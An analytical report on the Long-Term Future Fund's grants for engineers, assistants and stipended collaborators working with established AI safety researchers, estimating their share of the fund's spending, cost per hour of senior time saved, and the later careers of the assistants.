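# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for assistants to established AI safety researchers

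## What has the fund paid for, and how often?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to people and projects working to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, especially those from advanced AI. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and operated from 2017 until 2026. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants in that time, worth just under $35 million. Some of them paid for a person to help an established AI safety researcher, such as an engineer to build experiments or an assistant to collect data and write drafts. The fund had no programme for such grants, and their descriptions vary, so anyone studying them has to pick them out one by one from hundreds of others.

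### How the fund made its decisions

A small group of mostly part-time fund managers judged the applications. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers' farewell announcement, says the fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their working hours on research, policy or running organisations, as its grantees did. One manager investigated each application, and the others could score it and vote. Managers with a conflict of interest stayed out. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) payout report, a public account of that period's grants, Adam Gleave took no part in the vote on a grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student.

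In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write that the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that managers are more likely to find the rare big success by relying on individual excitement than on consensus. When setting a stipend, managers often started from about 70% of what the person could earn in industry (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). That report covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed a first screening.

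The fund no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The managers wanted to step back because they had work they thought more valuable, other funders had set up high-volume grantmaking in AI safety, and some of the managers' favourite grants created legal risk for the parent charity. They set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other long-term projects, and about $0.9 million to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor also takes applications from individuals and expects most grants to stay below $150,000, so grants for assistants could continue there, though its stated emphasis is on getting new organisations started.

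### Four forms of help

Research groups sometimes asked for an engineer. CHAI did so twice and chose the engineers itself. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report names two, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, who were already working with the group. Their funding went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that employs staff and buys services for university researchers. BERI also formally received the largest grant of this kind, $250,000 for a developer to work for Professor Philip Thomas. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as building a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, a family of machine learning methods designed for safety and fairness.

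An individual researcher could also apply for money to hire an assistant. The researcher again chose the assistant, but the employer might be a university, or there might be no employer in the usual sense. For example, Zach Freitas-Groff, a doctoral student in economics, planned to find assistants on the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

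More often the junior person applied, having already found a researcher to work with, and the fund paid a stipend. These grantees usually have no employer, so they go without health insurance, an office and operations support. Bergal and colleagues list these gaps among the drawbacks of living on grants. The senior researcher still had a large say in who got the job. David Reber received money in 2021 to work with Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student with a record in AI safety. When Reber left the project, James Bernardi applied to take it over, and Evan Hubinger, the fund manager in charge, preferred to let Cohen pick his own collaborators. The senior researcher in these cases is not always well established. In June 2023 the fund paid for Jay Bailey to work on one of Joseph Bloom's projects, four months after awarding Bloom a stipend of the same size for his own research.

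These stipends are not always easy to separate from the fund's much larger set of grants for independent research. This report counts a grant only if the recipient worked on somebody else's project. It leaves out Bilal Chughtai ($42,460, with mentorship from Professor David Bau) and Zachary Furman ($40,000, in Daniel Murfet's group at Melbourne), whose grants seem more like support for a young researcher's own work. It also leaves out the $316,000 the fund gave in 2022 to SERI MATS, now MATS, which places junior researchers with mentors and runs its own selection.

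The fund has also paid for administrative help from personal and executive assistants, who take over scheduling, paperwork and similar chores. All the known applicants for this help asked for anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell who chose or employed the assistants.

### The grants

The table lists the grants from September 2020 onwards that fit, or nearly fit, one of the four forms. Dates up to 2021 are those of the payout reports, and later dates are those of the decisions.

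| Date | Recipient | Amount | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineers for a group** | | | | |
| Sep 2020 | CHAI | $75,000 | Research engineer for technical projects | AI safety |
| May 2021 | CHAI | $48,000 | Wild and Wang as research engineers | AI safety |
| Dec 2021 | BERI, for Philip Thomas | $250,000 | Developer for 12 months, algorithm library | AI safety |
| Jun 2022 | Anonymous | $26,000 | Software engineering to revise a reinforcement learning paper | Borderline |
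| **Assistants for a named researcher** | | | | |
| Nov 2020 | Sam Clarke | $4,455 | Relocation to assist Jess Whittlestone | AI safety |
| May 2021 | Jess Whittlestone, Shahar Avin | $6,917 | Assistant on the lessons of COVID-19 | Outside AI safety |
| Jul 2021 | Zach Freitas-Groff | $11,440 | Data on how long laws last | Outside AI safety |
| Dec 2021 | Nick Wilson | $27,000 | Assistant on island refuges from sun-blocking disasters | Outside AI safety |
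| Dec 2021 | David Rhys Bernard | $11,700 | Four months' assistance on estimating long-term effects | Outside AI safety |
| Aug 2022 | Leah Pierson | $4,500 | 300 hours' help with a survey of bioethicists | Outside AI safety |
| Jan 2025 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | $16,698 | Five months' assistance | Unconfirmed |
| **Stipends to work with a researcher** | | | | |
| Sep 2020 | Charlie Rogers-Smith | $7,900 | Research with Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and Yarin Gal | AI safety |
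| Nov 2020 | Maximilian Negele | $3,579 | Longevity of institutions, with Phil Trammell | Outside AI safety |
| Nov 2020 | Nuño Sempere | $41,337 | Timing of philanthropy and forecasting, with Trammell and Ozzie Gooen | Outside AI safety |
| May 2021 | David Reber | $3,273 | Demonstration of a cautious AI agent, with Michael Cohen | AI safety |
| Jul 2021 | James Bernardi | $28,320 | Eight months on the same project | AI safety |
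| Jul 2021 | ALLFED, for Adin Richards | $3,600 | Food supply after nuclear war, under Mike Hinge | Outside AI safety |
| Dec 2021 | Benedikt Hoeltgen | $19,020 | Ten months with Mindermann and Brauner | AI safety |
| Dec 2021 | Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | Nine-month apprenticeship to John Wentworth | AI safety |
| Dec 2021 | Anson Ho | $4,800 | Speed of AI takeoff, with Vael Gates | AI safety |
| Nov 2022 | Alan Chan | $12,321 | Four-month research visit with David Krueger | Borderline |
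| Jan 2023 | Charlie Griffin | $35,000 | Assisting academics, training and own research | Borderline |
| Feb 2023 | Amrita Nair | $5,000 | Training on an experiment proposed by Evan Hubinger | Borderline |
| Feb 2023 | Jacob Mendel | $4,910 | One month in Will Bradshaw's biosecurity team | Outside AI safety |
| Mar 2023 | Max Kaufmann | $45,000 | Nine months with Owain Evans and others | AI safety |
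| Jun 2023 | AI Safety Support, for Jay Bailey | $50,000 | Six months on Joseph Bloom's project | AI safety |
| **Administrative help** | | | | |
| Jun 2022 | Anonymous | $78,000 | Shared personal assistant for researchers at two organisations | AI safety |
| Jun 2022 | Anonymous | $84,000 | Executive and research assistance for two researchers | Field given only as "longtermist" |
| Aug 2022 | Anonymous | $50,847 | Administrative support for a research team's chief executive | Borderline |

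Excluding borderline cases and those outside AI safety, the grants total roughly $750,000, about 2% of what the fund gave away in its lifetime. Half of this $750,000 went to three grants for engineers. Very little went to research assistants in the usual sense, who help a researcher with reading, data and drafts. The three such cases closest to AI safety total $28,070, and all were in Cambridge, England.

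### Three small grants in Cambridge

Sam Clarke had already secured a one-year post as research assistant to Jess Whittlestone at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on a project about the "mid-term" impacts of AI. The fund paid the $4,455 cost of moving there from New Zealand, because Cambridge University apparently covered such costs only for contracts of more than two years, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report. The fund is usually reluctant to pay what an employer should, but it made an exception for the move. The university would pay for the job itself.

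The next grant did pay for an assistant. Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, by then both listed as researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted help with a project to use the lessons of COVID-19 to improve the prevention of global catastrophes. They argued that the stories a society tells about a disaster shape its norms for decades, and cited their preliminary work on how novels, films, museums and school curricula had shaped the memory of the Holocaust. They expected the project to take ten years or more, in several stages, and the fund contributed $6,917 to its start. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the request, agreed with the aim but expected historical narratives to be very difficult to shape. She supported the grant because of the two researchers' earlier work for public and policy audiences. Her write-up doesn't name the assistant. The grant's label in the table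 reflects the project's focus on catastrophic risks in general, though both applicants also worked on AI policy. The managers chose this small grant as one of three highlights in a round worth $1.65 million.

The most recent known case is a January 2025 grant of $16,698 for five months of assistance to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance. The payout reports from 2020 to 2024 don't cover that month, and the amount and purpose remain unconfirmed.

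### Administrative help in 2022

Over three months in 2022, the fund made three grants for administrative help. The first was $78,000 for a personal assistant shared by researchers at two AI safety and governance organisations. The second was $84,000 for a year of "executive and research assistance" to two researchers, but the fund did not say how the hours would be divided between office work and research. The third supported the chief executive of a large research team. Each grant was larger than any stipend in the table, and the fund published a single line about each.

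### How large a share?

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Kaufmann's stipend and the two administrative grants of June 2022 clearly fit this category. These three make up 0.9% of the grants and 1.7% of the money. Including the five borderline cases raises the count to eight (2.4%), and including the Pierson and Mendel grants, which were outside AI safety, raises it to ten (3.1%). Two anonymous grants from March 2022 might also belong, one of $33,000 for a project with an AI research organisation and one of $45,000 for a project in an academic lab, but it is unclear from their descriptions whose projects these were.

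The share looks far higher in the five payout reports from September 2020 to December 2021, where ten of the 102 grants fit within AI safety and another seven fit outside it. The fund's priorities may have shifted as it grew, but a good part of the drop probably comes from how managers reported grants. They wrote at least a paragraph about most grants in 2020 and 2021, but only one line about most by 2023. The one-line summary of Hoeltgen's grant describes ten months of research on scaling laws or interpretability, and his plan to work with Mindermann and Brauner appears only in the longer note. Of the six AI safety stipends from 2020 and 2021, only Bernardi's has a summary that mentions a researcher the grantee would work with, so similar grants from 2022 would be impossible to identify now.

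Other grants are hidden for privacy. The fund made its first anonymous grant in November 2020, and public reports became optional for grantees in 2021. In the 327-grant period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. If their grants resembled the public ones, at most two more would be for assistants. They may not, though, because every known administrative grant is anonymous, which suggests that people who ask for an assistant care more about privacy than most grantees do. For May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues count 25 grantees who appear anonymously and 13 who do not appear at all.

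Some larger grants also include assistants. Anton Korinek's $71,500 for an online economics course included a graduate student's time, and the $98,000 for Palisade Research, a new organisation studying dangerous AI capabilities, covered a period in which it planned to hire a part-time research assistant. No public source gives the assistant's share of either grant. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025, but it can be filtered only by fund, date, grantee and size, not by kind of work.

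The figure for 2022 and early 2023 is at least 1%. A reasonable guess at the upper limit is 10%, the figure for the previous two years, when managers explained most of their grants.

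## When does an assistant raise a senior researcher's output?

The argument for paying an assistant is that experienced AI safety researchers are scarce and spend part of their week on work that somebody else could do, such as debugging code, collecting data or rerunning an experiment with new settings. An assistant can take over that work and leave the researcher more time for the rest.

AI safety mentors were scarce in 2021. Adam Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that no university lab except CHAI had a critical mass of technical AI safety researchers. He thought the shortage of mentors might soon ease, because more senior safety researchers were graduating and the growth in PhD candidates seemed to be slowing. Whether an assistant raises a researcher's output also depends on the people involved. A researcher who hands over the experiments may miss something odd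 in the results, and instructing the assistant may use up the hours saved.

### Counting the hours

A simple sum captures the trade, with every term in hours of the senior researcher's time:

*net gain = hours freed + assistant's own contribution − supervision cost*

The hours freed are hours the researcher would otherwise have spent on the assistant's tasks. The assistant's own contribution is work the researcher would never have got round to, measured in the hours the researcher would have needed to do it. Supervision time covers hiring and instructing the assistant, checking their work and repairing mistakes. The sum leaves out what the assistant learns, which is a separate benefit.

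Suppose that $75,000 pays for an assistant for 48 weeks, and that each week the assistant frees 8 hours of the researcher's time and contributes work worth another 6. The hours are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Supervision per week | Net gain per week | Net gain over 48 weeks | Cost per hour gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 14 hours | 672 hours | $112 |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 480 hours | $156 |
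| 10 hours | 4 hours | 192 hours | $391 |
| 14 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | No gain to buy |

If supervision rises from 4 hours to 10 and the assistant does the same work, each hour gained becomes two and a half times as expensive. Four hours is roughly a weekly meeting and some code review, but a beginner who gets stuck every day could easily need ten.

### What is an hour worth?

In the same May 2021 report, Gleave explained a $41,869 grant to an Oxford doctoral student, who planned to spend it on home office equipment, meal replacements, a cleaner and similar things. He guessed that $20,000 a year would buy such a student 2 to 8 more productive hours a week. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an extra hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time, and still weakly in favour of paying $100. He would lean against paying $200, with some uncertainty.

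On this scale, the assistant who needs 4 hours of supervision falls between weak support and leaning against, and the one who needs 10 is far too expensive. But the scale is for junior researchers, and Gleave said he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the person's fit and track record. If a senior researcher merits the full fourfold increase, the thresholds become $200, $400 and $800, so $156 is well worth paying and even $391 narrowly passes. An assistant is therefore much easier to justify for an outstanding researcher than for an average one.

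Fund managers supported some stipends partly because they valued the senior researcher's work. According to Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka had little information on Aysajan Eziz when he recommended a $45,000 grant for Eziz to apprentice with John Wentworth, but he considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in the field. Evan Hubinger had mixed feelings about the demonstration that David Reber wanted to build with Michael Cohen. He supported it partly because he thought researchers with a record like Cohen's should have "a sort of tenure", meaning support for their ideas even when a fund manager doubts them.

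Gleave also said the fund should pay slightly more for the time of people already in the field. He would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce 1. The total is 11 units either way, but researchers in a larger field spend more time communicating, and the field's reputation, which affects who joins later, depends partly on the average researcher.

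This argument supports the Oxford student's cleaner more than it supports assistants. Suppose one engineer raises the output of ten researchers by 10% each. The field then has eleven people producing 11 units, the same as in the option Gleave liked less. The engineer is still the better choice if they work with only one group, and so add little communication for everyone else, or if outsiders don't count engineers when they judge the field. Giving each researcher an assistant doubles the headcount, so each assistant has to raise output by far more than 10% to justify the hire.

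### The engineers at CHAI

The two grants to CHAI paid for people who would serve a whole group. The first was $75,000 in September 2020 for one research engineer. Habryka, who wrote it up, treated it mainly as unrestricted support for CHAI. Hiring an engineer seemed reasonable because much of CHAI's research involved machine learning experiments, which need a lot of programming. CHAI students had also told the fund that earlier engineers enabled them to do "substantially better work", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report.

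Habryka had more doubts about the research the engineer would speed up. Rohin Shah, who Habryka thought accounted for a large fraction of CHAI's impact, was about to leave. Habryka was also sceptical of safety research that stays close to mainstream machine learning. Some authors had told Habryka that peer review made them cut their most important contributions to AI alignment, or add simulations with trivially predictable outcomes. An engineer makes such simulations faster to produce, but they are a poor use of the time saved. Habryka put the chance of changing their mind about the value of similar future grants at about 20%, and noted that other managers had fewer reservations.

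Habryka also doubted that more money would raise the output of Stuart Russell, CHAI's director and best-known researcher. The money might even lower Russell's output, because managing an organisation takes time away from research. In the sum above, Russell could spend some of the hours needed for supervision while his students gained most of the hours freed. The grant therefore mainly benefited doctoral students, some of them advanced, and the case for it rests more on their output than on Russell's.

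Hubinger made that case directly in May 2021, when CHAI received $48,000 for Cody Wild and Steven Wang. Hubinger had a very high opinion of the researchers CHAI had produced, naming Shah, Gleave, Daniel Filan and Michael Dennis, and wrote that it would be "very unfortunate" if such people had to spend a lot of their time on engineering unrelated to alignment.

In the same write-up, Hubinger warned that, in his experience, a bad engineer can be worse than no engineer in many software projects. Poor code in a shared codebase creates code debt, meaning that everyone who builds on it later has to work around its faults or repair them. Hubinger expected less of this at CHAI because the engineers would work mostly independently, so the damage from a bad experiment would stay within that experiment. Wild and Wang had also already been doing this work at CHAI, so the fund could ask how it was going.

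The fund asked Gleave. Because he was a CHAI student, he stayed out of the vote and the final discussion on both grants, but in 2021 the managers spoke to him early in the evaluation, and he described the engineers' work as positive and quite helpful. Few people were better placed to judge it, though he also belonged to the group that would get the money and had worked with Wang on software. The fund disclosed his recusal and the conversation, and $48,000 is a modest sum, but the favourable reports on CHAI's engineers in both rounds came from people who stood to benefit. An estimate of the hours saved, or an opinion from someone outside the group, would have strengthened the evidence.

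### What Wild and Wang worked on

Wild and Wang are both credited on a contest and a large experimental study, and Wang is also credited on a software library. The contest, MineRL BASALT, invited teams to build AI agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as finding a cave or making a waterfall. The tasks had short English descriptions but no automatic score, so human judges compared videos of the agents. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers' plan, lists Shah as the first organiser and Wild and Wang as CHAI research engineers. They were helping Shah, one of the researchers Hubinger had wanted to spare from engineering, though he had already left CHAI and was at DeepMind.

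Turnout disappointed the organisers. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report about 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, compared with around 450 participants and 1,190 submissions for a sister contest. Only about five teams used their own methods instead of adapting the supplied code. The three winning teams used quite different techniques and did clearly better than that code, but even on the easiest task the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

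The experimental study gives a better idea of the work an engineer can take over. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent learns to copy human demonstrations better if it first learns a general way of summarising images. They tried five methods on ten tasks in three training set-ups, with at least five repetitions each, for a total of at least 750 training runs, not counting controls. The methods gave limited benefit over training on altered copies of the images, which is much easier. Wild is one of three joint first authors, so she did much more than routine work for a colleague.

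Wang's main contribution was to *imitation*, a software library for training agents on demonstrations and human preferences. It is the only one of the three with a published account of who did what. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) report that Wang was the primary developer of the original code, and that Gleave managed the project and reviewed code. Other researchers later moved the library to a newer programming framework. By 2022 it had seven algorithms and automated tests covering 98% of the code, and a widely used reinforcement learning library had dropped its own imitation algorithms in favour of it. It is a shared codebase, the kind of project in which Hubinger thought a bad engineer could do the most harm. Wang's code seems to have been a sound base for others, although they had to do more work to keep it current.

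Little of this can be credited to the grant with confidence. The contest fits the timing best, since its plan dates from July 2021, three months after the fund's payout date, and already describes Wang's imitation-learning code and Wild's research on image representations as earlier work. The contest's organisers thank Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, AI Journal, OpenAI and Google for financial support, and Chen and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy. Neither paper mentions the LTFF, but that doesn't rule the fund out, because its money reached the engineers through BERI.

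Authorship is a weak guide to time saved. It is good evidence that Wild and Wang contributed and that the group finished the work, but it doesn't show how many hours Gleave or Shah would otherwise have spent on the same code, or whether they would have dropped the project. It also leaves out an engineer who spends a week fixing somebody else's experiment and gets no credit. The notes on *imitation* are more informative because they record some of Gleave's supervision as well as Wang's output, but they don't give hours for either.

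### A developer for Philip Thomas

The largest grant for an engineer, $250,000 in 2021, went to a professor who had hardly managed one before. Philip Thomas wanted a developer to build a library of Seldonian algorithms. With these, the user sets a limit on some unwanted behaviour and the largest acceptable chance, δ, of exceeding it. If *g* measures how far a trained model goes over the limit, the algorithm must satisfy

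Pr(*g* ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A lender might require, for example, that the approval rates for men and women differ by at most 15 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. The algorithm splits the data in two, trains a model on one part, and uses the other to test, at the required confidence, whether the model will stay within the limit on new data. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

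Hubinger thought this framework centred on real safety concerns in a useful way, but was less excited about the existing algorithms. Bergal and colleagues report that the biggest caveat was Thomas's lack of experience: he had done very little hiring or managing of research engineers, so he might struggle to turn the money into productive work. BERI, a charity, and Hubinger, a fund manager, gave him some help. This shifted part of the supervision to them, but Hubinger's time was scarce too.

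The library was released. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents two code libraries and a graphical interface for setting the limits. The first author, Austin Hoag, lists BERI as his affiliation, and the paper acknowledges a gift from BERI. Hoag was very probably the developer the fund paid for, although the paper doesn't mention the LTFF. In one demonstration, on invented house prices, the Seldonian model predicted less accurately than ordinary linear regression and needed about 1,000 data points before it returned anything. But it never broke the fairness limit, which the ordinary model broke every time.

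piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* page lists 21 full releases of one of the two libraries between July 2022 and January 2024. Seldonian ML's *Changelog* shows that the developers added support for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building neural networks, over the same period. This continued development suggests that either the worry about Thomas's management did not come true or the help from BERI and Hubinger was enough.

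It is harder to tell how much the toolkit is used. Hoag and colleagues mention six groups of graduate students at their own university who were trying it out. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) both cite it, but the 2023 paper also acknowledges BERI and shares a federal grant number with the toolkit paper, so it probably comes from the same circle. The framework has meanwhile moved closer to Hubinger's concerns, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to training language models. The examples on Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* page are more ordinary and include university grades, criminal sentencing and insulin pumps.

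The $250,000 grant had to save Thomas 1,250 hours to break even if his time is worth $200 an hour, or 625 hours if it is worth $400. A professor could well need that long to write and maintain such a library alone. But Thomas would probably never have done it, so nearly all of the gain is the developer's own contribution. The value of that contribution depends on how much other people use the software.

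### A finished study of island refuges

A smaller grant outside AI had a clearer end point. The fund gave Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in New Zealand, $27,000 to hire a research assistant to help with a paper on which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. By the time the fund reported on the round, the team had finished the study and released two preprints, one on the main question and one on whether New Zealand could feed itself. The team found that some places could probably grow enough food for their populations in a nuclear winter, but food alone would not keep a technological society going if trade broke down.

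This grant had to save Wilson at least 135 hours, or about three and a half working weeks, to cost no more than $200 per hour saved. Two studies could easily take a professor longer than that. The task also had a defined question and an experienced academic in charge, which should have limited the supervision needed. The grant looks like good value, though Wilson's own hours on the project are unknown.

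### Do larger research groups produce more?

Studies of university research groups come closer to measuring the net gain, because a group's total output reflects the time its head spends on supervision. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) compared the publications of 398 heads of life-science groups in Britain with the size of their groups. Larger groups published more, but a group twice as large published less than twice as much. The paper estimated that the head of a group contributes about five times as much as the average member, and a postdoctoral researcher about three times as much as a PhD student.

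If the head works a 40-hour week, the average member would add the equivalent of 8 senior hours a week (a fifth of 40) after supervision, close to the 10 in the better version of the example above. At $75,000 for 48 weeks, each of those hours would cost about $195. This estimate is rough because biology labs differ from AI safety groups and papers are a crude measure of research. Successful scientists also attract more funding and staff, so the extra people explain only part of the link between group size and output.

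In a larger American study, *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022), Sam Zhang, Hunter Wapman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of staff from that of talent. They combined employment, publication and survey data on 78,802 academics at 262 universities, and concluded that academics at prestigious universities publish more largely because they have more funded students and postdocs. The extra papers were mostly written with members of the academics' own groups, while the number written without group members hardly increased with prestige.

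The American result suggests that most of the gain comes from what assistants contribute to joint work. If they mainly freed their supervisors' time, we would expect supervisors to spend at least some of it on papers written without their assistants. Wild's joint first authorship and the library for Thomas also fit this explanation better than the idea that assistants relieve researchers of chores. If so, an assistant's own ability matters more than the argument about scarce senior time implies.

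## What do the assistants learn, and where do they go?

The second aim of these grants was to turn assistants into researchers. It overlaps with the first because, if most of the gain comes from the assistant's own contribution, an assistant who learns quickly is more useful both during and after the grant.

### Learning on somebody else's project

A beginner who joins an experienced researcher's project starts with a question that the researcher thinks is worth answering. The researcher can point out mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and can later write a reference based on months of shared work. People on stipends for independent research have to find their own questions, feedback and references, and several fund managers doubted that this usually goes well.

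Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that he applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research, because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He did support a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi to work independently for a year, but Shimi already had a PhD, wanted a job at an organisation, and received about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger.

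In the same report Daniel Eth, a guest manager, listed the dangers of working alone when recommending a third grant for Tegan McCaslin's research on AI forecasting. Researchers can drift away from the questions that matter to their field. They get little feedback on their projects or skills, and good work may go unread because no colleagues pass it on. Eth thought McCaslin had avoided drifting but that the research had received less attention than it deserved. Working alone can also be hard on people. Zhang and colleagues report that the managers counted a university's social support and mental health safeguards in favour of funding a master's degree when they considered doing so.

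Gleave estimated that students who graduate from a lab focused on AI safety save roughly six months to a year of reading and clarifying their thinking, compared with graduates of other labs. That estimate is for a whole PhD, so an assistant who stays for eight months presumably saves much less.

Assistants also pick up their supervisor's topic, which may not be the best one. Gleave thought it reasonable for students to begin by imitating the people around them, because that gets them the most detailed feedback, as long as they later move to work that matters directly. Some never do, partly because teams tend to hire people who have done similar work. Gleave estimated a chance of about 25% that one Oxford doctoral student would not make this move within three years. An assistant to a safety researcher is already in the right field, but may spend the grant working on an approach that the fund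 manager doubts.

### Two assistants to Michael Cohen

Hubinger had such doubts about Michael Cohen's project. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an AI agent that considers many possible models of the world and plans for the bad ones. When the agent is unsure, it can leave the decision to a mentor, such as a human. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability 1 − δ, cause no "unprecedented events". The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

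Cohen wanted a working demonstration, and David Reber applied to help build it. Hubinger suspected that the guarantees would break down in deep learning, where developers cannot reliably control what kind of agent training produces. He supported the grant partly because of Cohen's record and partly because he expected Reber to learn a lot. Cohen had indicated that Reber was more excited about the theory, and Hubinger hoped the two would go on to do theoretical work together, which he found more promising than the demonstration. The request was also small, because Reber had lowered it after getting money elsewhere.

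Reber planned to do the work at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research for a few months. Habryka's biggest concern about earlier camps was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship. Cohen mentored Reber's team. The other members, according to AI Safety Camp, were Jamie Bernardi, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke.

The original agent needs too much computation for anything but very simple environments, so the team designed a cheaper one. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The team's agent keeps a whole distribution of possible values for each action and judges the action by a low quantile, *Q*ᵢ, defined by

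Pr(*Q* ≤ *Q*ᵢ) = *i*, with *i* < 0.5.

If *i* is 0.05, for example, the agent assigns a 5% chance to the action turning out worse than *Q*ᵢ. An action with unknown consequences has a wide spread of possible values, so its *Q*ᵢ is low and the agent avoids it or asks the mentor.

The team tested this in a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where one wrong step ended all future reward. The agent learned to outperform its mentor, stopped querying it for help, and never fell off. This was a real result for a four-month camp, but a test this small cannot settle Hubinger's doubt about deep learning. Some of the team wanted to continue with harder tasks, such as balancing a pole.

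Reber soon left the project, for reasons the fund did not publish, and "James" Bernardi became Cohen's new assistant. He is evidently the Jamie Bernardi from the camp, so he already knew the work. Hubinger noted his solid background in machine learning engineering and thought the project had a reasonable chance of success.

In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) writes that he had worked for two years at a company that makes sound recognition software and had joined the Oxford project part-time during the pandemic. He left the company when he applied for the grant, intending to finish the work and then do a PhD. While working independently in Cambridge, he met two people who were starting courses on major world problems and needed somebody to develop the one on AI safety. He planned to continue his research alongside the course, but demand for the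 course grew so fast that teaching took over. His forum profile, also titled *Jamie Bernardi*, mentions only "a brief research stint on pessimistic agents".

The courses became BlueDot Impact, which Bernardi and his co-founders set up in August 2022. BlueDot Impact says that more than 10,000 people have taken its courses and that it has raised $71 million. Bernardi has since moved into policy. He held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024 and co-wrote a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which published his work on AI companions, describes him as an independent researcher.

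Crediting BlueDot to the grant would be generous. The stipend let Bernardi leave his job, and he was living on it, or about to, when he met his co-founders. But one of them had already developed prototype courses and was looking for someone to run this one, so another person might well have taken the role. Bernardi's account is better evidence for the training argument. He says that spending "four long years" reaching the forefront of the field convinced him that newcomers needed a faster way in.

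Reber stayed closer to research. By the end of 2021 he was a doctoral student in AI at Columbia, and the fund gave him another $20,000, about six times his first grant, according to Bergal and colleagues. The money paid for outsourcing his chores so that he had time to read about AI safety and find mentors. The managers declined to also buy him out of teaching, because they thought teaching would be useful to him and were unsure about his own research.

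Reber describes himself on an undated personal page as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, supervised by Victor Veitch. He studies how to locate concepts that humans can understand inside language models, and hopes the work will help people monitor the models for long-term planning and deception. So Hubinger was right that Reber would do more AI safety work, but it was without Cohen and on a different subject.

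Their three teammates stayed involved too. In 2022 the fund gave Wache $62,040 to test her fit for theoretical research, Clarke $26,077 for career exploration and a related project, and Barnett $4,099 for equipment, according to Bergal and colleagues. So all five members of the team received money from the fund at some point. This may show that the camp trained them well, or only that people who join such a camp are keen on AI safety and know where to apply for funding.

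### Letting the researcher choose

Hubinger knew something about both Reber and Bernardi when he left the choice between them to Cohen. Habryka knew little about Aysajan Eziz when he backed Eziz's "apprenticeship in solving problems-we-don't-understand" with John Wentworth, so he relied even more on the senior researcher's judgment. The short public note doesn't explain why Wentworth took Eziz on.

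There are good reasons to trust the researcher's choice. Wentworth knew what his work required far better than a part-time fund manager could, and he would have to spend months supervising a poor choice. Gleave made a similar argument in May 2021 for giving David Krueger, a new Cambridge professor, unrestricted money for doctoral students. Krueger had a strong incentive to recruit good students, so it wasn't clear that the fund could judge them better. Gleave also saw the main risk, that the money might support a student the fund would not have chosen.

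But a researcher with a project to finish has reason to choose the person who is most useful now, even if someone else is more promising. *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) advertised six months of work on how structure forms in neural networks during training. The organisers leaned towards skilled experimenters with no knowledge of the underlying theory over weaker programmers who knew some of it. They also rejected a fair number of decent candidates for wanting part-time work. Hiring this way makes sense for a short project but is a poor way to find the best future theorist. Cohen's two assistants fit the same pattern. The experienced engineer suited the demonstration and then left technical research, while the assistant who preferred theory went on to a PhD.

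A researcher who chooses an assistant privately is also limited to people they have already met. Cohen found Bernardi in a team of five, whereas the open call drew 70 responses, and the organisers invited ten people to interview. The fund could have asked Cohen or Wentworth to advertise, though reading 70 applications also takes senior researchers' time.

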